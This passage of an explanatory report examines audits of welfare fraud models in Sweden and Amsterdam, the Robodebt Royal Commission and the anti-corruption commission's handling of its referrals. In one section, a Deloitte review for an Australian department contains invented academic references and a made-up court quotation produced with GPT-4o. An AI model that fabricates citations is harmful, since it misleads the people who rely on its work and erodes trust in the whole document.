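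The reporters got their data from ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency. ISF had studied the model for temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who stay at home with a sick child, and concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally. The agency rejected the finding. ISF still had its dataset and released it on request, although the agency had refused to release the same file.

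The file covered 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random group gave Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* the comparison group they had lacked in Rotterdam. The table compares each group with its opposite, so 2 means twice as high and 1 means no difference.

| Group | Chance of a flag | Chance of a wrong flag | How often a flag was right |
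|---|---|---|---|
| Women (compared with men) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background (compared with Swedish) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree (compared with a degree) | 3.3 | 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below the median (compared with above) | 3.0 | 3 | 1.09 |

The row for people with a foreign background resembles the second version of the worked example. The model's flags were right more often for this group than for other people, which the agency could cite in its defence. But people in this group with correct claims were 2.4 times as likely to be investigated as other people with correct claims. The figures for women are harder to defend, because women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men, and the model's flags on women were slightly less accurate.

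These ratios compare small numbers. About 978,000 people applied for the benefit that year and the model selected roughly one in 200, so any given applicant was unlikely to be wrongly flagged. The data was seven years old when the findings came out. The agency withheld the code and the list of inputs, so the reporters could not say why the model behaved as it did.

The reporters obtained a fairness procedure that the agency had designed and applied it to the 2017 data. The procedure first compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model flagged. A group fails only if its share has doubled, halved or moved by more than 30 percentage points. A group that makes up 40% of applicants and 69% of those flagged would therefore pass, even though its members are more than three times as likely to be flagged as everyone else. Only groups that fail go on to a second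 comparison, between their share of flags and their share of correct flags. Just one characteristic, higher education, failed the first comparison, and every group passed the second.

Payments could be delayed during an investigation, although the agency argued that being flagged was no disadvantage because a human investigator always made the final decision. Since the agency had a fairness procedure, it probably did see some disadvantage in being flagged.

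Its main argument for secrecy was that openness would help people cheat. This has some merit for the inputs and their weights, since a claimant who knew them might adjust an application. But nobody can use error rates by sex or birthplace to avoid a check, and the inspectorate had already published some of those rates. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions released a February 2024 internal assessment of its fraud model to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, under freedom of information rules. The assessment found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it examined, including age, disability and nationality.

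The secrecy argument also depends on how much cheating there is. The Swedish agency estimated that deliberate fraud in this benefit cost 800 million kronor a year. Its caseworkers had checked a random sample of applications without asking whether mistakes were intentional. The agency then counted every application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, which classified nearly a quarter of the faulty applications as deliberate. Lighthouse calculated that a four-day cut-off would reduce the share to just over 6%. The agency refused to explain why it had chosen two days, saying that the answer would help fraudsters.

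The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an investigation in June 2025, citing the Lighthouse article in its letter to the agency. The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY closed the case in November. Its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) explains that the processing it had meant to examine had ended and that the agency had no plans to resume it. An agency spokesperson said the agency had stopped to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

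The harm stopped, but nobody has ruled on whether the model was lawful during the years the agency used it. An agency that can end an investigation by switching off the system can also avoid a finding that its victims could use. Lund (2026) reports in *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI* that the authority opened another case in November 2026, on the AI tool Sweden's employment service uses to assess jobseekers for a support programme.

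### Amsterdam tests its own model

Amsterdam had seen other cities make mistakes and wanted to build a fair model. In January 2023, Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents for Smart Check, the city's planned welfare fraud model, and the city complied at once. *Trouw* and MIT Technology Review joined the project, which published its findings in 2025.

Smart Check was meant to pick out new welfare applications that needed a closer look. It used 15 pieces of information, which did not include sex, nationality or ethnic background. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more faulty applications among them.

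Data protection law kept the city from handing over applicants' records, so the reporters designed tests that city staff ran on the real data. The reporters received counts of correct and incorrect flags for eight groupings of applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the figures for the first version of the model, which show how much the results depend on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
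|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of correct applications wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That measure is also practical because a city can calculate it without knowing how many faulty applications the model missed.

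The city then ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. People of non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Westerners to be wrongly flagged. To correct this, developers gave more weight in training to Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose files had not. When they tested the new version on the same applications, this gap had almost disappeared, but the one between full-time parents and others had grown.

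Between June and August 2023 the city used the corrected model to screen real applications, and its bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, which were hardly any better at finding faulty applications than the caseworkers' investigations had been. In the Algorithm Register, the city had said it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. It abandoned the model in November 2023.

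No one has fully explained the reversal. Part of the problem was that the model learned from past investigations, in which more than half the cases had deserved a closer look, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients. A higher threshold would have cut needless investigations but might not have removed the bias. Amsterdam's experience is a good reason not to treat a fairness test on old data as proof that a model will be fair in use.

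The arrangement between the city and the reporters deals with the privacy objection fairly well, because no personal records left the building, but it required the reporters to trust the body they were examining. City staff could not reproduce exactly how they had divided the data for training and testing, and some of the figures they supplied differed from the city's published ones by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. Where the risk of tampering is higher, a third body should hold the data, as Statistics Netherlands did for the student grants.

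### A paid review with invented references

A department that does not want to open its system to outsiders can hire a reviewer. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework. The framework is the set of rules and software that suspends or cancels jobseekers' payments when they miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs. Deloitte had earlier designed the Dutch childcare model. The department set the questions, gave Deloitte the access it needed and published the report in July 2025.

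Chris Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report cited academic works that did not exist. It also quoted a passage from a judgment in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case, which had ended without a reasoned judgment. Rudge alerted the press, and in October the department published a corrected version, in which Deloitte disclosed using the AI language model GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee.

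The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Deloitte had found faults in the software and no clear way to trace its rules back to the legislation, and described the system as built on punitive assumptions about jobseekers. These findings came mostly from inside the department, so the false footnotes do not refute them. But Deloitte had replaced some of the invented references with several real ones, and Rudge took this to mean that the original claims had not rested on any particular evidence.

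He had a point, because outsiders could check the footnotes but not Deloitte's work on the software, and unreliable footnotes gave them little reason to trust the rest. Better evidence came in August 2025 from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whom the department had not hired. He reported that the framework had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers after parliament changed the law in 2022 and officials failed to update the system.

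## The Robodebt Royal Commission, 2022–2023

Testing a system shows whom it harms, but not who approved it, what warnings they had or what they told the Cabinet. Those questions about Robodebt were still open in 2022, although the Ombudsman, the tribunal and the Federal Court had all dealt with the scheme and a Senate committee had spent more than two years on it. Nobody had yet made the ministers and department heads answer questions with their own emails in front of them.

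### An inquiry into the previous government

Australia's governor-general, who represents the monarch, creates a federal royal commission by issuing Letters Patent under the Royal Commissions Act 1902. In practice, ministers decide whether to hold one. They also choose the commissioner, write the terms of reference, set the deadline and provide the money, but they have no say in the findings.

The Labor Party promised a royal commission on Robodebt before the 2022 election, won in May, and set one up on 18 August. Every minister who had run the scheme belonged to the Liberal–National coalition that Labor had just beaten. The Prime Minister's statement accompanying the findings, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, called the inquiry a key election commitment and blamed the "former Liberal Government". The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was a former chief justice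 of Queensland. Her terms of reference covered the scheme from its design to its costs, as well as how the government had responded to tribunal rulings against it and whether it had tried to discourage scrutiny.

Holmes issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents, and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that an extra 100,000 documents pushed the reporting deadline back to 30 June 2023. Holmes delivered her report on 7 July. She heard 115 witnesses in 303 hours of hearings, which the commission streamed online. The commission had a budget of about A$30 million.

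Holmes obtained both legal advice and Cabinet papers, the records that departments guard most closely. Legal privilege over advice to a department belongs to the Commonwealth, as the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* explains, so the government that called the inquiry could waive privilege over advice given to its predecessors. It had little political reason to keep that advice secret, whereas a Coalition government investigating itself would have had strong reasons to resist.

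In its submissions, the Commonwealth still denied that Human Services had breached its duties by not telling tribunal members about earlier rulings against averaging. It also argued that the tax office could lawfully share data without knowing exactly how Human Services would use it. Holmes rejected the first argument and doubted the second.

Parliamentary privilege limited how Holmes could use evidence about an audit and a Senate inquiry from 2016 and 2017. Two successive information commissioners, who had been responsible for privacy oversight of the scheme, declined to give statements or attend. She criticised their office's work as too muted but made no findings about either commissioner personally.

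Former ministers called the inquiry political. Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, rejected the findings against him and told parliament that the government was using the commission for revenge. The report gives this charge limited support. Holmes cleared one coalition minister of misleading the Cabinet, and wrote that anti-welfare rhetoric was not "confined to one side of politics". The choice of subject is more open to criticism, because her terms of reference covered a single scheme that one side of politics had run, but not income apportionment, the other unlawful way of calculating debts, which officials had used for decades under governments of both parties.

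### Following the 2014 advice

For example, the commission's powers allowed Holmes to trace from inbox to inbox the legal advice that Social Services later kept from the Ombudsman, and then to question the people who had received it.

In June 2014, compliance staff at Human Services proposed using averaged tax data to raise debts. They wrote that "legislation itself is not a barrier" and cited a section of the Social Security Act that allows averaging only in particular circumstances. None of the staff behind the idea was a lawyer. Information Age reported from the hearings that Social Services, which was responsible for the law, asked its own lawyers whether the method was legally defensible, and they answered that it might not be.

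On 16 January 2015 a Social Services official emailed Serena Wilson, the deputy secretary, strongly advising against the plan. Wilson told the commission that the legal advice he described was unequivocal. Finn Pratt, who ran the department at the time, did not remember receiving it, but called it "excellent advice" when he read it in the witness box.

Social Services sent its objections to Human Services, where general manager Mark Withnell passed them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". One of the two, Scott Britton, and another official, Jason Ryman, told the commission that they had known nothing of the Social Services advice until they testified, but emails showed that Britton had received the objections and Ryman had drafted a reply. All three men accepted in evidence that the reply had no sensible answer to the legal point.

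Withnell then produced a new draft of the ministers' briefing that mentioned neither averaging nor the need for new legislation, and deputy secretary Malisa Golightly asked Social Services to respond to it. Social Services restored the warning about legislation in softer words. The briefing Morrison signed on 20 February 2015 therefore told him that the law would have to change, but a reader could easily miss that averaging was the reason.

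The proposal that reached the Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee on 25 March instead stated that no legislation was necessary and that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. Holmes used the proposal's figures to show that officials had not changed the plan, which still involved 866,857 reviews. The expected gross savings had moved only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. She concluded that nobody closely involved could have believed that the plan no longer used averaging.

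In 2018, Social Services finally put the same question to an outside law firm, Clayton Utz. The firm's draft advice was potentially "catastrophic" for the scheme, according to InDaily Qld's *If legal advice isn't what the government wants to hear* (2022), which describes the evidence of Anne Pulford, the department's lawyer. The department paid the bill but never asked for a final version. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director, put all the legal advice into a folder with a chronology and pressed her managers about it, without result.

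In March 2019 the Australian Government Solicitor advised that Ms Masterton, a recipient who had gone to the Federal Court earlier than Deanna Amato, had a good chance of winning, and suggested getting a further opinion, possibly from the solicitor-general. Human Services took five months to send the request. The solicitor-general's opinion arrived on 24 September and confirmed the suspicions in-house lawyers had held nearly five years earlier. The minister, Stuart Robert, received it five weeks later, and on 19 November he announced the end of debts based solely on averaging.

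The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) says the scheme ended because the Federal Court found it unlawful, but the announcement came eight days before the court's orders in Amato's case. The courts deserve part of the credit because the lawsuits forced the department to ask for the legal opinion, which the government's account leaves out.

### Ministers, department heads and lawyers

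Morrison testified that officials had told him averaging was a "foundational way" in which Human Services worked. Holmes rejected this testimony as untrue. A few weeks after signing a briefing that said the law must change, Morrison took a proposal to Cabinet that said no change was needed. In her view, he should have asked why the two differed, and by not asking he allowed Cabinet to be misled.

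Her findings on the other ministers vary a good deal.

| Minister | Role | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Marise Payne | Human services, 2015 | Could rely on the assurance in the Cabinet proposal |
| Christian Porter | Social services, 2017 | Should have asked his department for its legal advice |
| Alan Tudge | Human services, 2016–2017 | Abused his power in the media; ordered no full review although he knew that families had linked two suicides to the scheme |
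| Michael Keenan | Human services, from December 2017 | Failed to satisfy himself that the scheme was lawful, though his department briefed him badly |
| Stuart Robert | Human services, 2019 | Defended the scheme in public with figures he knew could not be right |

Robert said that Cabinet solidarity had obliged him to defend the scheme. Holmes answered that solidarity never requires a minister to make statements he knows are false. The department head, Renée Leon, said Robert had remarked that "legal advice is just advice". Holmes thought he probably had, but attached no significance to the remark.

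Holmes was harsher about the most senior official, Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services from 2011 to 2017 and then Social Services until 2021. Campbell accepted that the Cabinet proposal could mislead and called her failure to correct it an "oversight". Holmes concluded instead that Campbell had known it was misleading and kept quiet, because Morrison wanted the measure and the savings depended on averaging.

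In January 2017 the official standing in for Campbell asked for legal advice on averaging, and Holmes found that Campbell had work on the advice stopped. Later that year Campbell decided that the consultancy PwC should not deliver a nearly finished report that described the scheme's faults. According to Holmes, Withnell had set out to mislead the Cabinet.

Leon took over Human Services in September 2017. In March 2019 she told the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed a section on legality from a follow-up report. When the Australian Government Solicitor's advice reached her that month, she did not correct her statement. Holmes found both the statement and the failure to correct it misleading. She also criticised Leon for being slow to pass on the solicitor-general's opinion, but saw no bad faith in the delay.

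The lawyers were best placed to stop the scheme. Annette Musolino, the chief counsel at Human Services, knew that her staff had found only weak arguments for averaging. She never put this in writing, and in 2018 she assured Leon that the legal position was strong. Pulford wrote the 2017 opinion that averaging was lawful as a last resort. Holmes thought Pulford had most likely known the opinion was wrong and given in to pressure from a colleague.

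Lawyers Weekly quotes Holmes's general verdict that the in-house lawyers took a "remarkably passive approach". They paid little attention to the social security legislation and left awkward advice in draft, where senior officials might never see it.

These findings about what people knew are inferences, and some are much stronger than others. Those on Ryman and Britton rest on emails the two men received or answered. For others, the documentary evidence was incomplete. A 2015 pilot had shown that about 60% of recipients did not respond to the department, so officials could expect averaging to produce debts for most of the people they contacted. A draft briefing with the results never went to Campbell. Holmes could only suggest that Campbell had preferred to hear the results orally, or that her staff had been afraid to bring her bad news.

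The scheme also made a net loss of A$565 million. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion but achieved about A$406 million, and running the scheme and winding it down cost about A$971 million. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving debts. Holmes was confident that there had been other deaths, but Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, could not say how many.

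### Fifty-seven recommendations

The report made 56 numbered recommendations and one more in its closing observations. Several address the points at which the 2014 advice had dropped out of consideration. The report recommended that a proposal to the Cabinet state whether it needs new legislation, include any legal advice on the question, and state whether the Australian Government Solicitor agrees. It recommended that Social Services and Services Australia either finalise draft advice within three months or record why they have not. Holmes thought that if the 2014 advice had gone to the Cabinet with the proposal, somebody might have asked what had changed. She also recommended stronger powers for the Ombudsman, and found that the office had failed to take a stand.

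Two recommendations concern automated decisions. In the list published by the Robodebt Royal Commission, Recommendation 17.1 asks the government to consider changing the law to create "a consistent legal framework in which automation in government services can operate". Wherever a department automates decisions, three conditions should apply:

- "a clear path for those affected by decisions to seek review"
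- information on departmental websites that the department uses automated decision-making, "explaining in plain language how the process works"
- access to business rules and algorithms, "to enable independent expert scrutiny"

The Royal Commission recommended that the Commonwealth consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with "the power to monitor and audit" automated decision-making (Recommendation 17.2). The body would examine the technical side of these processes and their effect on "fairness, the avoiding of bias, and client usability".

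In both recommendations, the Commission asked the government only to "consider" a reform, so a government could accept them and never legislate.

The government responded in November 2023 and accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, seven of them only "in principle", as the public sector union CPSU noted in *Government response Robodebt Royal Commission Report*. "In principle" meant that the government agreed with the aim but had another method in mind or wanted more time to think. It promised to develop a legal framework for automated decisions and, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, would consider a statutory body to audit them.

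The government rejected the 57th recommendation, which was to repeal section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act, the provision that exempts Cabinet documents from disclosure. Holmes wanted departments to keep such papers confidential only when they could point to a specific public interest in secrecy. The government answered that ministers must be able to argue freely in private and then present a united front. There is a real case for protecting those arguments, but the misleading proposal of March 2015 was a Cabinet document, and the exemption would protect similar proposals in future. Revealing the coalition's secrets had not hurt Labor, but repeal would have exposed Labor's own.

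### The missing law on automated decisions

The Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission* announced A$22.1 million over four years for reforms that included work on a framework for automated decision-making. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on the framework from November 2024 to January 2025. Seven months later, its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) still described the department as "considering" a framework.

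In the meantime, parliament authorises automation one law at a time, an approach Holmes had criticised as patching over problems. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written by the office that drafts government bills, says that a computer system needs express legislative authority before it can make an administrative decision. Officials planning such a law must first consult the Attorney-General's Department. The requirement for legislative authority deals with one of Robodebt's faults, since nobody had obtained legal authority for averaging, but it doesn't give people a right to an explanation or let outsiders inspect the rules.

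A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, showed the weakness. Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and Sacher (2026), both of the Human Technology Institute, were baffled that the bill allowed automated decisions in such a sensitive area "with so few safeguards". They proposed that the bill specify which decisions were safe to automate and add effective oversight and review. Parliament passed the bill in August amid denials about the role of automation (Weisenberger 2026, *Robodebt encore?*).

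By then the government had made the framework one of five AI safety priorities and given the attorney-general the lead, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill of her own. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would carry out both of Holmes's recommendations on automation.

The bill would require agencies to assess the risks of a system, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep a human accountable, according to the summary in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on OPAX, a site that tracks parliament. It would generally forbid automating decisions that call for discretion, and would not itself authorise any automation.

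Private members' bills rarely pass without government support, and according to a news article republished by Kate Chaney, the government is unlikely to support hers. A spokesperson for the attorney-general said consultations were continuing, to make the framework "appropriate, effective, and durable". In late November 2026 Chaney's bill was still before parliament and the government had not introduced its own. More than three years after the report, Australia had no general law on automated decisions by government.

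### A commission that ended with its report

Holmes could not press for the law herself, because a royal commission ends when it delivers its report. Hers published nothing more except a corrected edition four days later. That left the government, which had accepted the recommendations, to judge its own progress on them.

The commission could not punish anyone. Its findings have no legal force, and prosecutors would have to prove any offence from the beginning. An agency could find that a former employee had broken the public service code of conduct, but it could penalise only current staff. It was unclear whether the code's enforcers could investigate former department heads at all. Holmes recommended changing the law on both points.

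Holmes put her referrals of individuals for civil action or prosecution in a separate chapter and asked the government to keep it sealed so publicity would not prejudice later cases. The public could read what she thought of Campbell, Withnell or Musolino, but not whom she had referred. She sent parts of the chapter to bodies including the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had opened six days before she reported. It received six names, and its first decision about them led to an investigation of its own conduct.

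## The anti-corruption commission that was itself investigated, 2023–2026

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) opened on 1 July 2023 and received Holmes's sealed chapter five days later. The chapter referred six people for possible corruption. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as five public servants and Scott Morrison, though the public did not learn this until 2026. The NACC could force them to answer questions, as Holmes had, and could also formally find that an official had acted corruptly.

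On 6 June 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) announced that it would investigate none of them. The key reasons it gave were that the royal commission had already examined the conduct exhaustively and that another investigation was unlikely to uncover significant new evidence.

Eight days later, more than 1,200 complaints had reached Gail Furness, the Inspector of the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). Furness, a senior barrister, oversees the NACC and can investigate complaints about it, audit it and report to both houses of parliament. On 13 June she opened an inquiry into the decision, according to the NACC's briefing paper *Inspector's Inquiry into the Commission's decision not to Investigate the referrals* (2024).

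### What the Commissioner did after declaring a conflict

Paul Brereton, the first Commissioner, was a former appeal judge and an army reserve major general. He knew one of the six people well through his earlier work. Furness hired a retired judge, Alan Robertson, to find out what Brereton had done about this. *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (Robertson, 2025) reconstructs the events from emails, meeting notes and draft minutes.

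Brereton declared the conflict four times. On 3 July 2023, before the referrals arrived, he told his deputies that he would stay out of decisions about that person, and he delegated nearly all his powers to each of them. On 7 July he emailed colleagues that Deputy Commissioner Nicole Rose would lead on the referrals, and that he would "retain an overall interest in the policy questions", particularly what counted as corrupt conduct, because the answers would affect the NACC's later work. In August he wrote to the attorney-general that he would withdraw from decisions about the person and give the matter to a deputy.

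Brereton made the fourth declaration on 19 October 2023, at a meeting of the NACC's senior assessment panel. He said that Rose would be the decision-maker, then went through the reasons for not investigating the public servants.

He said the NACC's legal advice left some doubt about whether their conduct could count as corrupt, so a finding would probably end up in court. The NACC would have to let the accused bring evidence and perhaps cross-examine witnesses, and might then reach different conclusions from Holmes, which he thought would be against the public interest. He also thought a second inquiry was unlikely to expose more, because hers had been thorough. The NACC could not punish anyone, which was left to prosecutors or the public service's code of conduct process.

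Brereton stayed while the panel discussed these points, then left the room. Rose said she had heard no dissent and that the panel agreed on the same recommendation for all the public servants. Brereton returned for the discussion of how to explain the decision. He told the panel that the decision might be controversial but was right as a matter of fairness and public interest, and that he would write a report on the reasons. He later edited the draft minutes, which the NACC never finalised.

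Delegation is meant to keep a conflicted person from influencing the result. Brereton had delegated the decision, but he argued for one outcome in front of the people making it. He was also their superior, since the law requires a deputy to follow the Commissioner's directions. The NACC says he gave Rose no direction about the outcome.

### Apprehended bias

Actual bias means that a decision-maker favoured someone or had a closed mind. Apprehended bias exists if a reasonable observer might think that the decision might not be impartial. The test for apprehended bias is deliberately easy to meet, because investigators can rarely prove what was in a decision-maker's mind, and public confidence suffers whether or not the bias was real.

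Robertson concluded that Brereton had misjudged how far the conflict required him to stay away, and that his involvement had led to apprehended bias in the decision. Furness published her own report on 30 October 2024. The summary on her website, *Inspector's Report into the National Anti-Corruption Commission's decision not to investigate referrals* (Inspector of the National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2024), identifies Brereton's actions after he declared the conflict as the main issue. She found that he had "engaged in officer misconduct" (quoted in Johnson, 2024).

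The finding was less serious than the term "officer misconduct" suggests. Under the law that created the NACC, the term covers unlawful or oppressive conduct, but also conduct that arises from a mistake of law or fact. Brereton's conduct fell into the last category, and Furness called it an error of judgment. She made no finding of actual bias or intentional wrongdoing, and she expressly did not criticise Rose.

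The NACC defended Brereton in a public statement the same day. It said the referrals had arrived in its first week, when it had no settled procedures and had to interpret its own law for the first time. It also said the relationship was professional and the two had never socialised except at official functions. Brereton accepted sole responsibility for the mistake and compared it to a judge being reversed on appeal.

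The pressure of the first week explains why Brereton wanted a say in the legal questions. But he could have settled the meaning of "corrupt conduct" in general terms, outside a meeting about these six people, and by October the NACC was three months old. The comparison with an appeal is also generous to him, because judges who misread a statute have made an ordinary professional error, while Brereton had misjudged his own role in a case that involved someone he knew.

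Furness's inquiry was narrower than many of the complainants had wanted. Robertson's instructions excluded the merits of the refusal, so he did not say whether the NACC should have investigated. Furness recommended that an independent person decide that question afresh, which the NACC had already agreed to after reading Robertson's opinion.

### Twenty-one months to open a file

In December 2024 the NACC appointed Geoffrey Nettle, a retired judge of the High Court, Australia's highest court. Two months later he reversed the decision, finding that every referral raised a corruption issue and that investigating them was in the public interest.

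| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 July 2023 | The NACC receives the six referrals |
| 19 October 2023 | The panel agrees not to investigate the public servants |
| 16 April 2024 | Rose formally records the decision to take no further action |
| 6 June 2024 | The NACC announces it |
| 30 October 2024 | The Inspector publishes her finding |
| February 2025 | Nettle reverses the decision |
| 4 April 2025 | The investigation, Operation Myrtleford, begins |
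| March 2026 | The investigation ends |

The NACC took 21 months to start an investigation that lasted less than a year. Nearly eight months of that delay passed between the panel meeting and the announcement, before anyone had complained. The Inspector's inquiry took another four and a half months, during which the NACC hired the government's law firm and three barristers to help it respond.

The NACC had a reasonable argument for declining. Holmes had just questioned the same people about the same emails, and a second set of compulsory hearings would prolong the suspicion against them. The NACC also had other work, and by October 2024 it was running 29 corruption investigations and 31 preliminary ones. The public service commission was running its own inquiry into breaches of the code of conduct, which reported its findings in September 2024.

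Brereton had told the panel that code of conduct proceedings could provide a remedy, but these could not punish officials who had already left the public service.

### Two findings and four people cleared

Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour led Operation Myrtleford. Nettle, the judge who had ordered the investigation, was chief adviser. His dual role was perhaps unfortunate, although deciding that a case should be investigated is very different from deciding that someone is guilty. The team gathered documents under compulsory notices and questioned more than 40 witnesses, including all six people referred.

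Kilgour found that two of the six, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's summary, Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 about the 2014 legal advice. Kilgour found that the other four had not acted corruptly, and no one was referred to prosecutors.

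The results partly support both sides of the earlier dispute. Brereton had warned that the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) might contradict the royal commission, and it did. Holmes had concluded that Withnell set out to mislead the Cabinet, but the NACC, in its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), was not satisfied of this. It accepted that by late February 2015 two colleagues might have persuaded him that the scheme needed no new legislation. It did find that he had deliberately told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not use averaging, when he knew that it would.

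This does not seem to have harmed the public interest. Withnell received a narrower and better supported finding than the one already published. The four people cleared also benefited, because the 2024 decision not to investigate would have left Holmes's referrals unanswered.

The NACC's clearance of Morrison is compatible with Holmes's finding that he allowed the Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the advice had changed, because a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being dishonest. The NACC was deciding whether he had been corrupt, and concluded that he was entitled to rely on what his department told him. The analysis in Monash Lens objects to this outcome because ministers who are careful enough can always say that nobody advised them.

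The NACC's other prediction, that a new investigation would turn up little, was wrong. Withnell admitted to Kilgour that he wrote the changes that made the proposal appear to drop averaging and that he had always known it involved averaging. Wilson accepted that she had probably left the 2014 advice out of the first reply to the Ombudsman. These admissions were important to the case against them.

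### Answers that a jury could not hear

The same admissions could not help convict either of them. Suspects can normally refuse to answer police questions that might incriminate them. Parliament removed that right for NACC witnesses and in return barred prosecutors from using their answers against them, a protection called "use immunity".

Kilgour therefore had to consider the case against Withnell and Wilson twice. First she used all the evidence, including their answers to the NACC, and found serious corruption. Then she put those answers aside and asked whether the remaining evidence, which included their testimony to the royal commission, could prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The Myrtleford report treats that testimony as admissible against them.

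She considered two offences: dishonestly influencing a public official and giving false information to one. Without Withnell's admissions, there would be reasonable doubt about how far he was involved and what he intended. Without Wilson's admissions, a jury could not rule out that someone else had removed the 2014 advice, or that she had believed what she told the Ombudsman. The report says it would have been appropriate to refer both of them to prosecutors if the admissible evidence had been strong enough.

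The NACC probably lost no convictions by forcing the two officials to talk. The case was too weak without their admissions, and neither had much reason to make them voluntarily to the police. Forcing them to talk produced a public finding where there might otherwise have been nothing. A police-style investigation in 2017 or 2018 might have found better evidence while memories were fresh, but the government was still defending the scheme then.

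The remaining sanction is mostly damage to reputation. The NACC also made no recommendations, saying the government had already carried out Holmes's reforms to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

Critics also complained that the NACC had held every hearing in private. Private hearings were fair in one respect, because a public accusation can seriously harm witnesses in a corruption case, and most of those referred turned out not to be corrupt. But the public cannot see how investigators pressed the six, or compare their manner and answers with their appearances before Holmes. The NACC partly made up for this by publishing its reasons in a report of more than 400 pages. The government also promised to release the sealed chapter, according to Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, so that readers could compare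 what Holmes had suspected with what Kilgour found.

### The Commissioner's other conflict

By the time the Myrtleford investigation ended, Brereton was in trouble over his ties to the military. Before joining the NACC, he had led an inquiry into possible war crimes by Australian soldiers in Afghanistan for the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, the military's internal watchdog. After his appointment, he kept answering the watchdog's questions about that inquiry. He told a parliamentary hearing in December 2025 that he had done so about 22 times since 2023, according to AAP's *Anti-corruption boss faces inquiry over defence ties*.

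The work was unpaid and informal, and Brereton knew things about the Afghanistan inquiry that few others did. But the NACC also handles corruption complaints about Defence, so he was helping part of an organisation his own agency might have to investigate. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland wrote to him in 2025 that his declarations of interest, including the one from August 2023, did not explain the nature and extent of this work. *Commissioner in hot water over defence ties* (Alvaro, 2026) quotes the letter.

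Nobody outside the NACC seems to have been managing the conflict. A Department of Defence briefing paper (2026) says that Brereton had declared no conflicts to the military watchdog since his appointment, and that he was responsible for managing any that arose from his NACC role. Pearls and Irritations' *Conflicts, corrections and confusion* reports that Furness criticised him for not telling the NACC's senior executives, and that she had received 90 complaints since 1 July 2025, most of them about Defence.

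In October 2025 Brereton withdrew from considering any referral that involved Defence interests, whether or not an outsider might see a conflict. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) explained that cutting his current ties would not have been enough, because his old relationships would remain. This was a much stricter rule than he had applied to Robodebt, when he withdrew only from making the decision, but it meant that the head of the anti-corruption agency could no longer work on a large part of the government.

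Critics also objected to how the NACC answered them. Open Forum's *Rebuilding trust in the trust commissioner* points out that in 2024 the NACC's website had a page describing some concerns about the commission as "misinformation". An agency can fairly correct errors, but that year the Inspector had upheld the central complaint about the Robodebt decision.

Furness opened an investigation into the Defence ties in early 2026. On 25 May Brereton resigned, effective 6 July, three years into a five-year term. Rose, who had made the 2024 decision, also resigned that month. In a statement published by the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), Brereton denied any impropriety and said that attention to him personally was distracting from the NACC's work. He said the NACC had received 7,624 referrals, assessed more than 92% of them and published seven investigation reports, with 34 investigations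 still under way. The next day, Furness told a Senate hearing that a third investigation into Brereton's conduct was in progress.

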